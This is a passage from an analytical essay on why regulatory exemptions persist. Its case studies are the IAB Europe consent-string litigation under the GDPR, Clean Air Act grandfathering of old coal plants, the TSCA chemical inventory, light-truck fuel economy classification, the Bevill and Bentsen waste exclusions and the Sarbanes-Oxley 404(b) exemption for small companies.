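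IAB Europe built the tool on the assumption that the string wasn't personal data under the GDPR, since it recorded preferences and not names. IAB Europe also assumed that it wasn't a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, since it only wrote the standard. If both assumptions were true, IAB Europe had no GDPR duties for the string. No lawmaker or regulator had granted that exemption. It existed in practice because a trade body had built it into a tool that much of the industry then adopted.

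Complaints began in 2019. On February 2, 2022, the Belgian Data Protection Authority rejected both assumptions and fined IAB Europe €250,000. It also faulted the association for not keeping a register of its data processing, appointing a data protection officer or carrying out an impact assessment. These failures follow from the original reading, because an organization that believes it isn't a controller has no reason to do any of the three.

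IAB Europe appealed to the Brussels Market Court, which referred the questions of scope to the EU Court of Justice. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising*, the EU court held on March 7, 2024 that the string is personal data, particularly when it can be linked to an identifier such as an IP address that the framework's members can obtain. It also held that IAB Europe is a joint controller because its standard plays a decisive part in setting the purposes and means of the processing, even though the association doesn't collect or store the data itself. But the court limited IAB Europe's responsibility to the recording of preferences, unless the association also helps determine what advertisers do with the data afterward.

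The case went back to the Market Court in Brussels, which ruled on May 14, 2025. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reports that the court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but endorsed the regulator's reasoning and confirmed the fine. However, the court rejected the finding that IAB Europe was also a joint controller for processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB, the protocol that runs the auctions.

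People who relied on others to explain the ruling got very different accounts. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed it as confirming the association's limited role. Sirdata, which sells consent software, announced that the ruling confirmed the framework's "full legality". MediaPost ran the opposite headline, *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025). *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*, by Debusseré and Roex, who represented the complainants, denied that the court had annulled the decision, but the regulator's own account contradicts this. A website owner who heard the news only from a consent vendor could reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed.

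Little had changed commercially. Rijo (2026), in *Global Vendor List*, counted 953 advertising companies in October 2026 on the register that IAB Europe publishes weekly and that consent platforms across Europe read. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining consent management platform*, estimates that €40 to 50 billion of European advertising revenue depends on the consent signal. Some people have looked for a replacement, and LexisNexis' *EU advertising consent after Brussels Market Court* (2025) reported on a German professor's alternative a few months after the ruling. *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), a study from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, found that much of the market's innovation has moved away from the aims of EU privacy law.

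The case supports the early steps of the mechanism. An industry built its reading of a scope clause into a shared tool, and that reading governed practice for almost seven years after the GDPR took effect, roughly as Waldman would predict when companies act first and courts are slow. The case doesn't support the step in which judges adopt industry's reading of the law. By 2024 the framework was the standard way to record consent for advertising, yet the EU's highest court rejected the industry's reading of the definitions. The framework remained in use without the exemption it had created.

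A shared tool may even have made the gap easier to close. If every website had recorded consent in its own way, regulators would have faced thousands of separate arguments about whether those records were personal data. With the framework, the complainants could challenge a single design by acting against one organization.

IAB Europe is now asking for something closer to what Edelman described. *Less permission, more math* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a guide in which the association asks EU regulators to count privacy-protecting technology as a reason to reduce GDPR fines, and to consider it when deciding whether a company has a "legitimate interest" in using data without consent. If regulators agree, installing an industry tool would become evidence about whether a firm had complied.

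### Why many vendors would welcome a wider scope

The number of privacy technology vendors grew quickly as the GDPR took effect, from 51 profiled by the International Association of Privacy Professionals in 2017 to 192 in its report the following year. Audit firms stood to lose work from an exemption that freed smaller companies from an audit duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US financial reporting law of 2002, and they opposed it.

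Vendors' products also weaken a common argument for exempting small firms, that compliance costs them too much. Waldman accepts that outside vendors can do things a startup couldn't do itself, and that buying a tool is often cheaper than building one. The Computing Research Association's paper suggests that AI could automate part of the work. The savings may be uneven, because large companies can test products thoroughly and bargain for changes, while small ones take what is on sale. Even so, if lawmakers justified an exemption by first-year compliance costs, the case for it should look weaker once a market for tools exists.

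How vendors respond probably depends on the kind of change. If lawmakers lower a headcount threshold, a software company gains customers and has little to change in its product. If they redefine who counts as an employee, it has to rebuild forms and contracts for existing customers, who may not want to pay for the work. Compliance infrastructure therefore ought to protect definitions more strongly than numbers. The consent framework fits that pattern because the dispute was over definitions, but IAB Europe also had a more direct reason to resist, since the wider reading of the GDPR made it a regulated party.

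## What happened when environmental rules exempted existing plants and products?

The Clean Air Act's exemption for existing power plants dates from 1970, and economists have studied its effects more closely than those of most other carve-outs. The owners were mostly protecting the plants themselves, not compliance software or templates.

### Why Congress expected old plants to close

In 1970 Congress told the EPA to set national emission limits for new plants. A coal boiler above 73 megawatts whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Sulfur dioxide harms the lungs and causes acid rain. Existing boilers had no such national limit, and states decided how strictly to control them as long as the outdoor air met national standards.

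Congress widened the gap in 1977 with New Source Review, a permit program for anyone who builds a large source of pollution or makes a "major modification" to one. New coal boilers had to remove up to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide that their coal would otherwise produce, which in practice meant installing a scrubber to strip the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Getting a permit for a new coal boiler took 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014.

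Lawmakers thought the gap would close by itself, because people then expected a coal plant to last about 30 years. At a hearing, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee said most of the 200 coal plants then more than twenty years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years". But the law did not set a 30-year limit, and over 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

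### Why the plants stayed open

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) explains the delay with a model of when firms replace machines. Upkeep costs more as a machine ages, and a firm keeps the machine until a year's upkeep costs as much as the machine earns that year. Earnings depend on the price of new machines, because firms buy new ones only if the earnings will cover that price.

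In a made-up example that ignores interest, a new power plant costs $900 million, and its upkeep starts at zero and rises by $2 million every year. Firms will build plants if each earns $60 million a year before upkeep. Over 30 years the plant earns $1.8 billion, which covers $900 million of upkeep and the $900 million purchase price. In year 30 upkeep reaches $60 million, the same as the plant's yearly earnings, so the plant closes.

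Now suppose a law requires $325 million of pollution equipment on new plants only. Firms won't build a plant unless it will earn $70 million a year, so the price of electricity rises until new plants earn that much. Old plants sell at the same price, so they also earn $70 million a year, and their owners now keep them open for 35 years.

Suppose a plant is 25 years old when the law passes. Without the law, it would have made $25 million after upkeep in its last five years. Now it will make $100 million over ten years. Without the exemption, the owner would close the plant rather than spend $325 million on the same equipment, so the exemption is worth $100 million. The owner is like Coate and Morris's firm that starts out in the favored sector.

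If old plants are dirtier than new ones, a stricter standard for new plants can temporarily increase total pollution. Stavins warns that this increase can last a very long time for long-lived assets such as power plants. He also explains why such rules are politically attractive. Existing firms benefit when newcomers face higher costs, environmental groups often support tough standards for new plants, and legislators can put most of the burden on future factories.

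### What counts as a modification

An old plant lost its exemption if its owner made a physical change that increased emissions. This rule was meant to stop owners from rebuilding old plants piece by piece. Routine maintenance didn't count as a change, so the value of the exemption depended on how the EPA and the courts interpreted "routine".

*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) traces the dispute over which plant overhauls counted as routine. In 1988 the EPA decided that Wisconsin Electric's plan to overhaul several coal units was not routine, and a court agreed in 1990. In 1992 the EPA adopted a softer rule that let a plant become more efficient without a permit, even if it then ran more and polluted more.

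In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. The department wanted them to install modern controls or shut the plants, and to pay up to $27,500 per violation per day. The companies said the government had radically redefined routine work such as replacing worn steam tubes and turbine blades. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed replacing failing blades with more efficient ones, and an EPA official ruled that this was a major modification. The company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output at its earlier level.

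The Bush administration took the industry's side. Under a rule the EPA issued in August 2003, work counted as routine if its annual cost was no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital costs. At that rate, an owner could have spent the price of a whole plant in five years without needing a permit. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006.

Definitions this vague create a lot of work for lawyers and engineers. When the EPA proposed changing a related definition in 2026, Trinity Consultants published a briefing for industry, *Begin Actual Construction* (2026), within weeks. But the opponents of strict enforcement that Bushnell and Wolfram describe are utilities, their trade groups and the National Coal Council, not consultants. A consultant can sell advice about a new definition as easily as about the old one, while strict enforcement may force a utility to spend hundreds of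 millions of dollars or close a plant.

### What the studies found

The effect of the exemption is hard to measure because exempt boilers are also older. Bialek and colleagues used the program's staggered rollout. It covered large utility boilers first, industrial boilers above 29 megawatts from 1984, and much smaller ones from 1989, so one boiler could be exempt while another of similar age was not. They also collected each state's own sulfur rules back to 1970 to separate the effect of lenient state rules from that of the federal exemption.

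They found that exempt boilers ran about 787 more hours a year, or about 33 days, and emitted more sulfur dioxide for each hour they ran. An exempt boiler was also 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year. Fewer than 2 percent of boilers retired in an average year, so the exemption cut the chance of retirement by 84 percent. The effect was weaker where state rules were strict, as we should expect if the exemption was the cause, since it saved owners less money there.

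Bialek and colleagues estimate that, without the exemption, about 500 exempt boilers would have emitted 1.6 million tons less in 1998 than the 5.2 million they actually emitted. They put the damage from the extra pollution at $65 billion that year, or around $40,000 a ton. The dollar figure depends heavily on one estimate of the harm per ton, but the finding that exempt boilers lasted longer and ran more does not.

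In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) modeled the choices of boiler owners. Each year the owner can keep a boiler or replace it with a coal or non-coal one, and can also add a scrubber, buy cleaner coal or change how hard the boiler runs. Replacing the boiler forfeits the exemption. Heutel fitted the model to about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, 87 percent of which were exempt at the start, and simulated other policies.

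In Heutel's simulation, power plant emissions in 1995 would have been 60 percent lower if Congress had ended the exemption in 1985. Heutel also simulated a weaker standard for new plants. Owners built more new boilers, as Stavins's theory predicts, but pollution rose because more of those boilers burned coal instead of oil or gas. So in Heutel's model, strict rules for new plants slowed replacement without increasing pollution, and the extra pollution came from exempting old plants.

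Bushnell and Wolfram's results are weaker. Plants in strictly regulated areas were more likely to retire than plants elsewhere, which seemed to contradict the theory. However, a utility can replace a plant with one in the next county, where the rules may be looser. Among plants in strict areas, those surrounded by other strict areas were much less likely to retire, which Bushnell and Wolfram call "suggestive evidence" that the exemption kept plants running longer.

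Bushnell and Wolfram also tested the industry's complaint that enforcement was stopping useful repairs. The National Coal Council had called New Source Review "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units". If so, efficiency should have suffered when enforcement tightened. Plants that already had scrubbers had little to fear from the 1999 lawsuits, so they served as a comparison group. Plants without scrubbers cut their capital spending more, but Bushnell and Wolfram found no discernible effect on operating costs or fuel efficiency over the few years they studied.

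The studies broadly agree that the exemption kept old plants open longer, but they disagree more about pollution. Bushnell and Wolfram cite an earlier study, covering 1969 to 1983, which found that regulation made power plants older without significantly changing total emissions. The studies disagree partly because they address different questions. Tightening the standard for new plants may have little effect on total pollution, even if applying the standard to old plants would have reduced it a great deal.

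### Was the exemption a mistake?

Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that retrofitting old plants is expensive, but argue that an exemption without significant limits creates bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify it. They concede that the Bush administration's looser policy allowed some worthwhile upgrades, but object that it discouraged others that owners would have made without it.

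Revesz and Jack Lienke later called the exemption the Clean Air Act's "tragic flaw" in their book *Struggling for Air*. *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016), the transcript of a panel on the book, discusses what a better exemption would look like. Revesz didn't think old and new plants needed to meet the same standard. He was concerned with how large the difference was and whether it would ever end.

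An end date could have mattered a great deal in the earlier example. If the exemption had expired when a plant reached 30 years, the life Congress had in mind, the owner of the 25-year-old plant would still have made $75 million in the remaining five years. That is three times what the plant would have made if Congress had passed no law, so the end date hardly seems unfair to the owner.

William Bumpers, a lawyer who has represented coal plants, defended the exemption on the same panel. He argued that requiring controls on every major source in 1970 would have been politically impossible and economically disastrous, and that much of the money would have gone to plants that weren't making anyone's air unsafe. States were also supposed to control any plant, including old ones, that pushed the local air over the national standards.

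Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, develops this last point into a reply to the book. In 1970 Congress wanted to regulate plants by the harm they did rather than by the technology available. The Senate committee wrote that existing sources "should meet the standard of the law or be closed down", and states had to achieve clean air within three years. National limits on new plants were meant to stop regions with clean air from using lenient rules to draw industry away from dirty regions. That concern didn't apply to existing plants, so in Oren's view Congress hadn't set out to spare them. He also doubts that Edmund Muskie, the senator most responsible for the law, could have foreseen acid rain or had the power to force controls on old plants.

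Lienke answered this on the panel, before Oren's article appeared, by arguing that the other half of the law failed. In 2010 about 40 percent of Americans still lived in areas that missed at least one air quality standard. States often didn't enforce their own limits, and when some took plants to court, judges set later deadlines. Owners also built very tall smokestacks, which sent the pollution to other states. Congress restricted the practice in 1977 but didn't require owners to take down existing stacks. Lienke also pointed out that the Clean Water Act, passed only two years after the Clean Air Act, did set national standards for existing sources.

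The two sides are closer than they seem. Oren agrees that old plants stayed open much longer than expected, partly because new ones needed scrubbers, and he also blames the EPA for not using its other powers. If he's right about Congress's motives, the exemption was reasonable as long as the states did their part. When they didn't, it was no longer justified, but by then the owners had a valuable exemption to protect.

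### The exemption in 2026

Since 1990, administrations of both parties have mostly worked around the exemption instead of ending it. That year's acid rain program required owners to hold a permit for each ton of sulfur dioxide their plants emitted, whatever the plant's age, and later rules limited pollution that crosses state lines. Standards for mercury and other toxic pollutants led owners to spend billions of dollars on controls, and mercury emissions halved between 2004 and 2014. Bialek and colleagues found that the damage from the original exemption shrank as these rules tightened.

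Cheap natural gas also led many old plants to close. Bumpers said that scrubbers for a 600-megawatt plant cost about $500 million and that few owners could justify spending that much when competing with efficient new gas plants. In terms of Stavins's model, new plants had become cheap again, so old ones earned less and closed sooner.

New Source Review still applies to an existing plant only when its owner makes a major modification, and recent decisions have made the review harder to trigger. Under the EPA's rules, a project must meet two tests to count as a major modification: it must cause a significant increase in emissions, and so must the plant's projects over five years taken together. For sulfur dioxide, "significant" means 40 tons a year. Suppose a project adds 60 tons a year at one boiler and removes 30 at another. If the first test counts only increases, the project exceeds the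 threshold and moves to the second test. If the first test also counts decreases, the net increase is 30 tons and the project is not a major modification.

The first Trump administration chose to count both, as the law firm Liskow explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's NSR "Project Emissions Accounting" Rule* (2026). The Biden administration proposed revising this policy, but the EPA withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Eased Emissions Accounting Mandates in Permit Review* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the policy on July 28, 2026. Guillén notes in *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (2026) that the court left room for challenges to individual projects.

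Two further changes are under discussion:

- In EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a proposal from May, owners could build parts that don't emit pollution, such as foundations and some buildings, before they get a permit. A group of states objected, in a comment that the California Attorney General has published, that this abandons an approach nearly fifty years old in order to speed up AI data centers.
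- A House bill would count a change as an increase only if the plant's highest hourly emission rate exceeded that of the previous ten years, according to PRIA's *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act*, a bill summary. A boiler that emits one ton an hour could go from 4,000 hours a year to 7,000 after a refit, adding 3,000 tons, without triggering a review. A committee approved the bill by 28 votes to 23 in January 2026, as wtfvote.us' *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* records.

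The permitting overhaul that Congress sent to the president on December 1, 2026 is a separate bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) lists titles on environmental reviews, clean water and endangered species in the version that senators introduced, but none on the Clean Air Act.

The workarounds are also easier to undo than a change to the statute would have been. In 2024 the EPA issued carbon dioxide rules that covered existing coal plants directly. The agency later announced in a fact sheet that it had repealed most of those rules on September 14, including the ones for existing plants and for coal plants that undergo large modifications (EPA 2026).

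### Chemicals already in use

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated chemicals much as the Clean Air Act treated power plants. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance. The about 62,000 chemicals already on the market when the reviews began in 1979 went onto a list called the inventory, and companies could keep making them without review.

The EPA could investigate listed chemicals, but it could order a company to test one only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to a lot of it. Such findings were hard to make without tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that by the mid-2000s the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. The EPA spent ten years preparing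 a ban on most uses of asbestos, but in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of it because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option.

The exemption also favored old chemicals over new ones. A manufacturer with a possibly safer substitute had to go through a review that the existing product had never faced. This benefited firms that already had factories and customers for listed chemicals, so here too the investment was mainly in plants and products.

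Compliance infrastructure also developed around the inventory, as suppliers certified that their ingredients were on it and firms built the check into their purchasing. Congress still reformed the law in 2016. It kept the inventory but required the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals by set deadlines, with at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at a time, and no longer required the agency to choose the least burdensome restriction. The House passed the bill by 403 votes to 12. The chemical industry supported it, partly because several states had begun to write their own rules and companies preferred a single national system.

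Progress since then has been slow. By the end of 2024 the EPA had issued final restrictions on five chemicals under the new law, including asbestos and the solvent trichloroethylene, and in 2025 it began reconsidering some of them. In 2019 the agency found that a little over 40,000 of the roughly 86,000 chemicals on the inventory were still in commercial use. An evaluation takes about three years, so if the EPA evaluated 20 chemicals at a time, it would need some 6,000 years to finish them all. Most chemicals will never need a full evaluation, but forty years of exemption still left a large backlog. The European Union dealt with a similar backlog by requiring companies to register existing chemicals, with safety data, by deadlines that ran from 2010 to 2018.

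### Cars that count as trucks

Fuel economy rules show what can happen when firms can redesign a product to fit a more lenient category. In 1975 Congress required each manufacturer's new vehicles to average a minimum number of miles per gallon, with separate standards for cars and "light trucks". The lower truck standard made sense when most trucks were work vehicles for farmers and builders. In the late 1990s cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and light trucks 20.7.

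The definition of a light truck depended on design features, such as an open cargo bed, seats that come out to leave a flat floor, or four-wheel drive with high ground clearance. Manufacturers could therefore build vehicles that families would use as cars but the government would count as trucks. Chrysler gave the PT Cruiser, a small wagon, removable rear seats and a flat floor. Subaru raised the Outback slightly for the 2005 model year so that it would qualify as a truck.

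The averaging rule made this especially valuable. Suppose a company sells 80,000 pickups that get 18 miles per gallon, which is below the truck standard, and 70,000 wagons that get 25. If the wagons count as cars, they lower the car average, bringing it closer to a violation. If they count as trucks, they raise the truck average to 20.7, and the company meets the standard without improving its pickups.

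Light trucks made up about a fifth of new passenger vehicles in 1975, about 30 percent in 1990, half in the mid-2000s and 63 percent in 2022. The rules don't explain all of this growth. Gasoline was cheap in the 1990s, many buyers liked sitting higher up, and a 25 percent tariff on imported trucks, in place since 1964, gave American manufacturers another reason to concentrate on them. Stavins cites a 1983 theoretical study showing that fuel economy standards could change the mix and number of vehicles enough to cancel some or all of the fuel savings. But sales figures alone can't show how much of the shift to trucks the standards caused.

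The effect on design is easier to see because manufacturers responded to the exact wording of the definition. Regulators reclassified many two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles as cars from the 2011 model year, but the four-wheel-drive versions could still count as trucks. The truck share fell to a little over a third, then climbed to its present level within about a decade.

As with power plants, the costly investment was in the product. Developing a new model line can take several years and more than a billion dollars, while an engineer or lawyer who knows the definition costs little by comparison. In 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the fuel economy standards to zero, which removed most of the category's value under those rules, but the manufacturers still have the factories and models they designed around the category.

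## Why do temporary exemptions become permanent?

Congress set no end date for the old power plants' exemption because it expected the plants to wear out. An obvious remedy is to make an exemption temporary from the start. Lawmakers and regulators have tried this with industrial waste, audits of small companies and the derivatives that pension funds trade. Of these exemptions, only the European Union's for pension funds has ended completely, expiring in June 2023 after several extensions.

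| | Mining, fossil fuel and drilling waste | Audits of small companies' financial controls | Pension funds' derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1980 | 2003 | 2012 |
| Stated reason | The EPA knew too little about the risks | Small companies needed time to prepare | Funds had no cheap way to supply cash collateral |
| Planned end | When the EPA had studied each waste and ruled on it | A date chosen by the regulator | A date in the law, by which time someone would have found a solution |
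| Delays | The EPA missed 1983 deadlines and was still issuing rulings in 2002 | Repeated, until June 2010 | Repeated, until June 2023 in the EU and June 2025 in the UK |
| Outcome | Permanent for most of the wastes | Permanent in 2010, wider in 2012 and 2020 | Ended in the EU, permanent in the UK |

### Waste that the EPA had to study first

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 required the EPA to decide which wastes were hazardous and to control them from creation to disposal. When the EPA proposed its rules in December 1978, it put off most of them for six "special wastes", including mining waste, the ash from power plants, and the mud and brine from oil drilling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Background on and Implementation of the Bevill and Bentsen Exclusions*, the agency had little information about these wastes, but its limited data suggested that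 they came in very large volumes, posed relatively low hazards and didn't suit the controls it had designed for other waste.

In October 1980 Congress exempted several kinds of waste from hazardous waste rules until the EPA decided whether to regulate them. The Bentsen Amendment covered drilling waste, and the Bevill Amendment covered mining waste, cement kiln dust, and the waste from burning coal and other fossil fuels. The EPA had to study each waste and report to Congress by a set deadline. According to EPA's *Special Wastes*, the agency then had six months to make its decision. A late study therefore prolonged the exemption. The delay cost the exempt companies nothing, and any harm fell on people who lived near the waste.

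According to EPA's *Legislative and Regulatory Timeline for Mining Waste*, the agency missed its October 31, 1983 deadline for a report to Congress and was sued over the delay the following August. It responded with a plan to interpret the mining waste exemption more narrowly. It sent Congress the report on December 31, 1985, and in July 1986 it ruled that most waste from digging up and crushing ore would remain exempt. It then withdrew the plan for a narrower interpretation, which led to another lawsuit in 1988.

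After the second lawsuit, the EPA narrowed the mining exemption. By June 1991, only twenty wastes from smelting and other mineral processing were still exempt, such as the slag from copper and lead smelters, and the rest of these processing wastes came under the ordinary hazardous waste rules. This was nearly eight years after the study was due.

The EPA ruled on the other wastes one at a time until 2002, and with few exceptions it decided against regulating them as hazardous waste. The Congressional Research Service stresses that these rulings didn't mean the wastes were safe. The EPA generally found harmful substances in them and ways that people could be exposed, but it concluded that cradle-to-grave controls might not be practical and that other state and federal laws could be adequate.

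The best argument for a permanent exemption was the volume of coal waste. In 2011, regulated hazardous waste in the United States totaled 34.3 million tons. The country's 589 coal plants produced about 130 million tons of ash and similar waste that year, by the industry's estimate, so including it would have made the hazardous waste system almost five times as large. The volume problem existed in 1980 and persisted, so it is a better reason for a permanent exemption than a shortage of information.

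But some of the facts behind the rulings did change. When the EPA decided in 1988 to leave drilling waste exempt, it did not consider the volume or contents of wastewater from shale gas wells, because the fracking boom came later. The 1980 amendments required the agency to decide once but did not require it to review that decision.

### Coal ash and the "hazardous" label

In December 2008 an ash pond failed at a power plant in Kingston, Tennessee, releasing 1.1 billion gallons of slurry that covered more than 300 acres and destroyed homes. The cleanup cost an estimated $1.2 billion. The EPA, which had ruled in 1993 and 2000 that coal ash should stay exempt, reopened the question. In June 2010 it proposed either regulating ash as hazardous waste, with some standards adapted to it, or setting standards for ash ponds and landfills under the part of the law that covers ordinary solid waste. Under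 the second option, the agency could not enforce the standards itself and would depend on states and citizen lawsuits.

By then, manufacturers of concrete and wallboard were using more than a third of power plants' coal ash. Ash recyclers, led by the American Coal Ash Association, objected strongly to the first option. The EPA planned to leave recycled ash exempt under both options, but the recyclers worried about stigma. They argued that if ash in a landfill was legally hazardous, builders would not want the same ash in a school or a house, and the recycling market would shrink.

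Environmental groups predicted the opposite, that expensive disposal would give power plants a reason to sell more ash. The EPA estimated costs and benefits under both assumptions, and the results differed enormously. Nobody could find out which assumption was right without applying the label. Similarly, voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model reject a reform because they can't tell how they would fare under it.

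In April 2015 the EPA chose the solid waste option, so coal ash now has federal disposal standards but is still exempt from the hazardous waste rules. It's hard to say how much the recyclers' argument contributed, since the problem of volume was also a reason to choose that option. Utilities also had hundreds of ash ponds by then, which the hazardous waste option would in effect have phased out. But the recyclers are a good example of what Pierson's account predicts. They were not the firms that Congress had exempted, but they and their customers had built businesses on the assumption that ash was an ordinary material.

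The rules have loosened since. In 2016 Congress let states run their own ash permit programs with the EPA's approval, and gave the agency some power to enforce the standards. Willson (2026), *EPA eyes granting Alabama oversight of coal waste*, reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed handing oversight to Alabama, three years after the Biden administration rejected a similar plan. The agency has also approved Virginia's program, according to Water Online's *EPA Finalizes Virginia's Coal Combustion Residuals Permit Program*. On the day of the Alabama proposal, it suggested a new kind of permit, which Law360's *EPA Floats New Permits For Proposed Coal Ash Regs* describes as a way to help more companies benefit from the agency's proposed ash rules.

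### Audits that small companies never had to get

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 deals with internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve large payments. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine them and report on the managers' assessment.

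Section 404 had no exemption for small companies until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, created one by postponing their deadlines. Companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of $75 million or more have needed the audit since 2004. The SEC (2026) says it granted smaller companies a series of delays between 2003 and 2009 because they might find the work harder.

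The last delay gave small companies until June 15, 2010 to comply. The House of Representatives had already voted in December 2009 to make the exemption permanent, so the audit firms wanted compliance to start before it became law. Cindy Fornelli, who ran their lobby group, the Center for Audit Quality, told The Accountant that she hoped small companies would quietly comply in June. By August, she said, the firms could argue that "they are doing it already so why are we arguing about this?"

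Duties are hard to repeal once companies have paid to comply, because continuing then costs them less, and Fornelli was counting on this effect. But the deadline applied only to financial years that ended on or after June 15, 2010, so a company whose year ended in December would not have had its first audit until early 2011. Congress made the exemption permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, before most small companies had spent the money.

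Congress did not exempt companies just above the $75 million line. A company with a float of $80 million had been getting the audit for about six years and had to continue, while one with a float of $70 million had never started and was now permanently exempt. Companies so close in size are unlikely to differ much in costs or political influence, so the most plausible explanation is that Congress adopted the line the SEC had drawn years earlier for its deferral. This supports Coate and Morris's claim that a temporary policy can determine a later one. A defender of the exemption could reply that any threshold separates similar companies, and that $75 million was as sensible a choice as any.

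Congress may also have learned from the early audits, which cost far more than the SEC had projected. Had legislators known that in 2002, they might have exempted small companies from the start. The Accountant reported that BDO, an accounting firm, took the exemption as a sign that Congress was listening to small companies' complaints about costs in a weak economy.

### How the exemption grew

BDO also said in 2010 that the exemption could spread to larger companies, because Dodd-Frank ordered a study of how to cut costs for those with floats between $75 million and $250 million. SEC staff published the study in April 2011. Audit fees had risen steeply at first but fell significantly after regulators simplified the auditing standard in 2007, and the staff recommended no change in who needed the audit. The Center for Audit Quality (2011) reports that the staff found no specific evidence that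 the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection. The staff also saw no sign that an exemption alone would persuade companies to list their shares in the United States. In the Center's *CAQ Reacts to SEC's SOX Section 404(b) Study* (2011), Fornelli said she was "pleased".

A year later Congress widened the exemption anyway. The JOBS Act of 2012 freed newly public companies from the audit for up to five years unless they grew very large, and the revenue limit is now $1.235 billion. In 2020 the SEC also exempted most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and a public float below $700 million.

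In May 2026 the SEC proposed going much further. The audit currently applies to "large accelerated filers", which have a float of at least $700 million and make up 35.4 percent of reporting companies, and to some companies in the tier below. The proposal would limit the audit to the top tier and raise that tier's threshold to $2 billion, which would shrink it to 19.2 percent of companies. A company would also have to have been public for five years to enter the top tier. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October 2026.

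The stated reason for the exemption has changed. The SEC first wanted to give small companies time to prepare. It now argues that lower costs will encourage companies to "go and stay public", pointing to a drop in the number filing reports from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. That number kept falling through the exemptions of 2010, 2012 and 2020, although it might have fallen faster without them.

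The SEC also argues that it is restoring an old balance. When it created the top tier in 2005, the $700 million threshold covered about 18 percent of companies and nearly 95 percent of the market's public float. Rising share prices have since pushed those figures to 35.4 and 98.8 percent, and a $2 billion threshold would return them to roughly their 2005 levels. This is a fair argument about the tier's original purpose, which was to make the largest companies file their reports sooner. But the $700 million threshold did not determine which companies needed the audit in 2005, so restoring the tier's old coverage would not restore the audit's.

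Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the proposal, calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the audit, reducing the number that do by 58 percent. Georgiev argues that Congress designed the 2012 exemption to ease new companies in temporarily, and that the proposal would make it the permanent default for any company below $2 billion. Some much larger companies would also be exempt for a while. GE Vernova, an energy company with about 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion, already gets the audit but would be exempt until it has filed its own reports for five years after splitting from General Electric.

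The Center for Audit Quality has opposed a five-year exemption that applies regardless of company size, in its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Audit firms have an obvious interest because they sell the audits. But the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals and had no audit fees to lose, lobbied on the same side in 2010. Both groups lost that year, when the exemption passed despite opposition from the industry with the most to gain from a broad audit requirement.

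### Was the exemption justified?

Small companies pay more for audits when they lose the exemption. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 98 companies that outgrew the exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median increase in audit fees was $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption, on top of $80,000 the year before. Fees rose more slowly the following year, by a median of $47,000. GAO cautions that its sample may not represent all companies. Audit fees also exclude the staff time that companies spend on the audit.

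Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that small companies paid proportionately more than large ones even after the 2007 reform. They regard this as some support for the exemption but note that it doesn't prove the audit costs more than it is worth.

*Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* estimates what investors lost by comparing how the quality of financial reports changed after Sarbanes-Oxley at exempt and covered companies. The study finds that quality got significantly worse only at the exempt companies, and suggests that Congress may have made the exemption permanent too early.

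*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of them wrongly reported that their controls worked and then didn't fix them, which lowered their operating performance by $719 million. Investors also learned of the problems late, which delayed $935 million in share price declines. The delay didn't cause those declines, but anyone who bought the shares in the meantime overpaid. Shareholders of all exempt companies gained from the lower fees, while the losses fell on the shareholders of a few.

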